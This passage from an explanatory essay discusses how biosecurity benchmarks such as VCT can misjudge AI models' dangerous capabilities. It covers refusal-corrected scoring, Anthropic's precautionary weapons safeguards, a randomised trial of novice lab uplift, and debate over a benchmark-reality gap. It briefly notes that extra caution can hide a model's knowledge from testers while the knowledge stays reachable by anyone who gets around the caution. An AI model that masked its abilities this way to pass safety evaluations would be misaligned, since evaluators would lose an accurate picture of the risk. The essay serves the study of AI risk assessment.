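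A model trained to turn down dangerous requests can also look less knowledgeable than it is if testers count its refusals as mistakes. In a report on an unreleased model it had tested, SecureBio noted that two earlier models refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two related test sets. It therefore corrects scores for refusals before comparing them. Without this correction, a developer could lower a model's score by making it more cautious, even though anyone who got around the caution could still obtain the knowledge.

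A low score is good evidence that a model can't do something, provided the tester has tried properly to draw out its best performance. For example, a model that does no better than a beginner on troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be a good laboratory adviser. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, since answering questions is only part of what a person would need to cause harm. But it does mean the developer no longer has the reassurance of a low score.

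When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this precautionary. It had not shown that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but rising scores on its tests meant it could "no longer confidently rule out" that possibility.

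Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds with known weapons of this kind, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company now assesses whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up considerably. Scoring above the specialists' average on VCT doesn't settle that, and there are few automated tests that might. The reviewers knew of none that Anthropic had introduced for this purpose since May 2026, and they asked for new evaluations made with outside groups, more tests with human participants, and independent risk assessments.

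A test can therefore stop being useful for a safety decision well before it saturates. VCT still had half its questions left to separate stronger models from weaker ones, but it could no longer show that a model knew less than a specialist once models passed 22%.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on what the high scores meant in practice comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model part of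 a virology workflow. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the researchers chose them partly for their results on VCT.

The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The group with AI succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group either. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with AI and 55.3% without.

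The results showed some sign of a smaller benefit. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days earlier, and a larger share of them got past 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes no benefit.

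Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why models with such high test scores gave so little help. Experts write the VCT questions in technical language, and an expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better follow-up, which a beginner often can't do. The models frequently gave wrong answers in the DNA-assembly task, and participants with AI requested the right materials no more often than the others, although they sent their first requests sooner. Some of the work also depends on manual skill and on recognising healthy cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

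A benchmark also gives every model a clear question with the right picture attached, whereas in the laboratory, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. That didn't obviously hold them back, since neither the number of images nor the amount of AI use predicted success at cell culture. But it makes a multimodal test score a poor guide to what these users got from the models.

The trial can't show that the models were harmless. For the core tasks, its data are compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from a quarter as often to 2.6 times as often as people without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the formula used earlier for comparing two models, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320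 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. A model from the end of 2026 would be a much more capable assistant, perhaps one that runs specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate. A new trial would take months and many laboratory volunteers, while a developer can run VCT on a new model in an afternoon, so developers will keep relying on test scores even though they know the scores have disagreed with laboratory results once.

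### Two readings of the same gap

One reading of the trial is that test scores overstate practical effect. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI sees this pattern in AI generally and calls it a "benchmark-reality gap". He said on Epoch AI's podcast that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer graduate science questions like those in GPQA, he would have expected far larger economic effects than had appeared when models were scoring around 50%. He suspects that long, messy real-world work is inherently difficult to turn into test items with a scoring rule.

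Scale Labs' leaderboards suggest how wide that gap can still be. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software engineering tasks. The best score on the Remote Labor Index is 21.25%, from the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The index consists of real jobs from a freelancing site, and human graders judge whether the results would satisfy the customer. Most of the jobs produce multimedia files, where a person can spot at a glance an error that the model can't see in its own work.

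The other reading is that a gap of this kind offers little protection. Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has saturated, and a developer releases a model that scores 98% and a year later one that scores 99%. The second model could be slightly better at the same questions or vastly more useful to someone with bad intentions, and the test couldn't show which. A modest result in one trial of older models doesn't show which either. The two readings are compatible, since a high score can be weak proof of practical ability without that weakness being evidence of safety.

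Adamczewski's colleague Greg Burnham thinks people expect the wrong thing from benchmarks. On the same podcast, he argued that a saturated GPQA score shows that a model can answer other self-contained science questions of that difficulty, as long as nobody trained on the test. GPQA doesn't measure how much the model helps a working scientist. Burnham reasons similarly about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. In his view, success on it should mean that a model can be given a self-contained piece of work lasting less than a day, which matches his own experience, but it isn't a good reason to expect whole professions to be automated.

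On this view, the VCT result and the trial are compatible. The models answered virologists' written questions better than virologists did, but that result was not enough to predict how beginners using those models would perform in a laboratory, which is what the trial measured.

Adamczewski objects that "tasks like these" has no clear boundary. People inevitably want to generalise a little further than the test, and nobody can say in advance how far is safe. The safe distance can be short, as an experiment on clock reading shows. According to Stanford HAI's summary, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the makers of Video-MME, trained models on 5,000 computer-generated clock faces. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles but still failed on photographs of real clocks and on dials with distorted shapes or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour hand with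 the minute hand also got worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

A model trained this way might do well on any test made of similar drawings, and a reader who saw only the score would reasonably conclude that it could tell the time. Checking this would take a second test with clocks that look different. If the score stays high, the model can probably read clocks in general, but if it drops sharply, the model had learned only one style of drawing.
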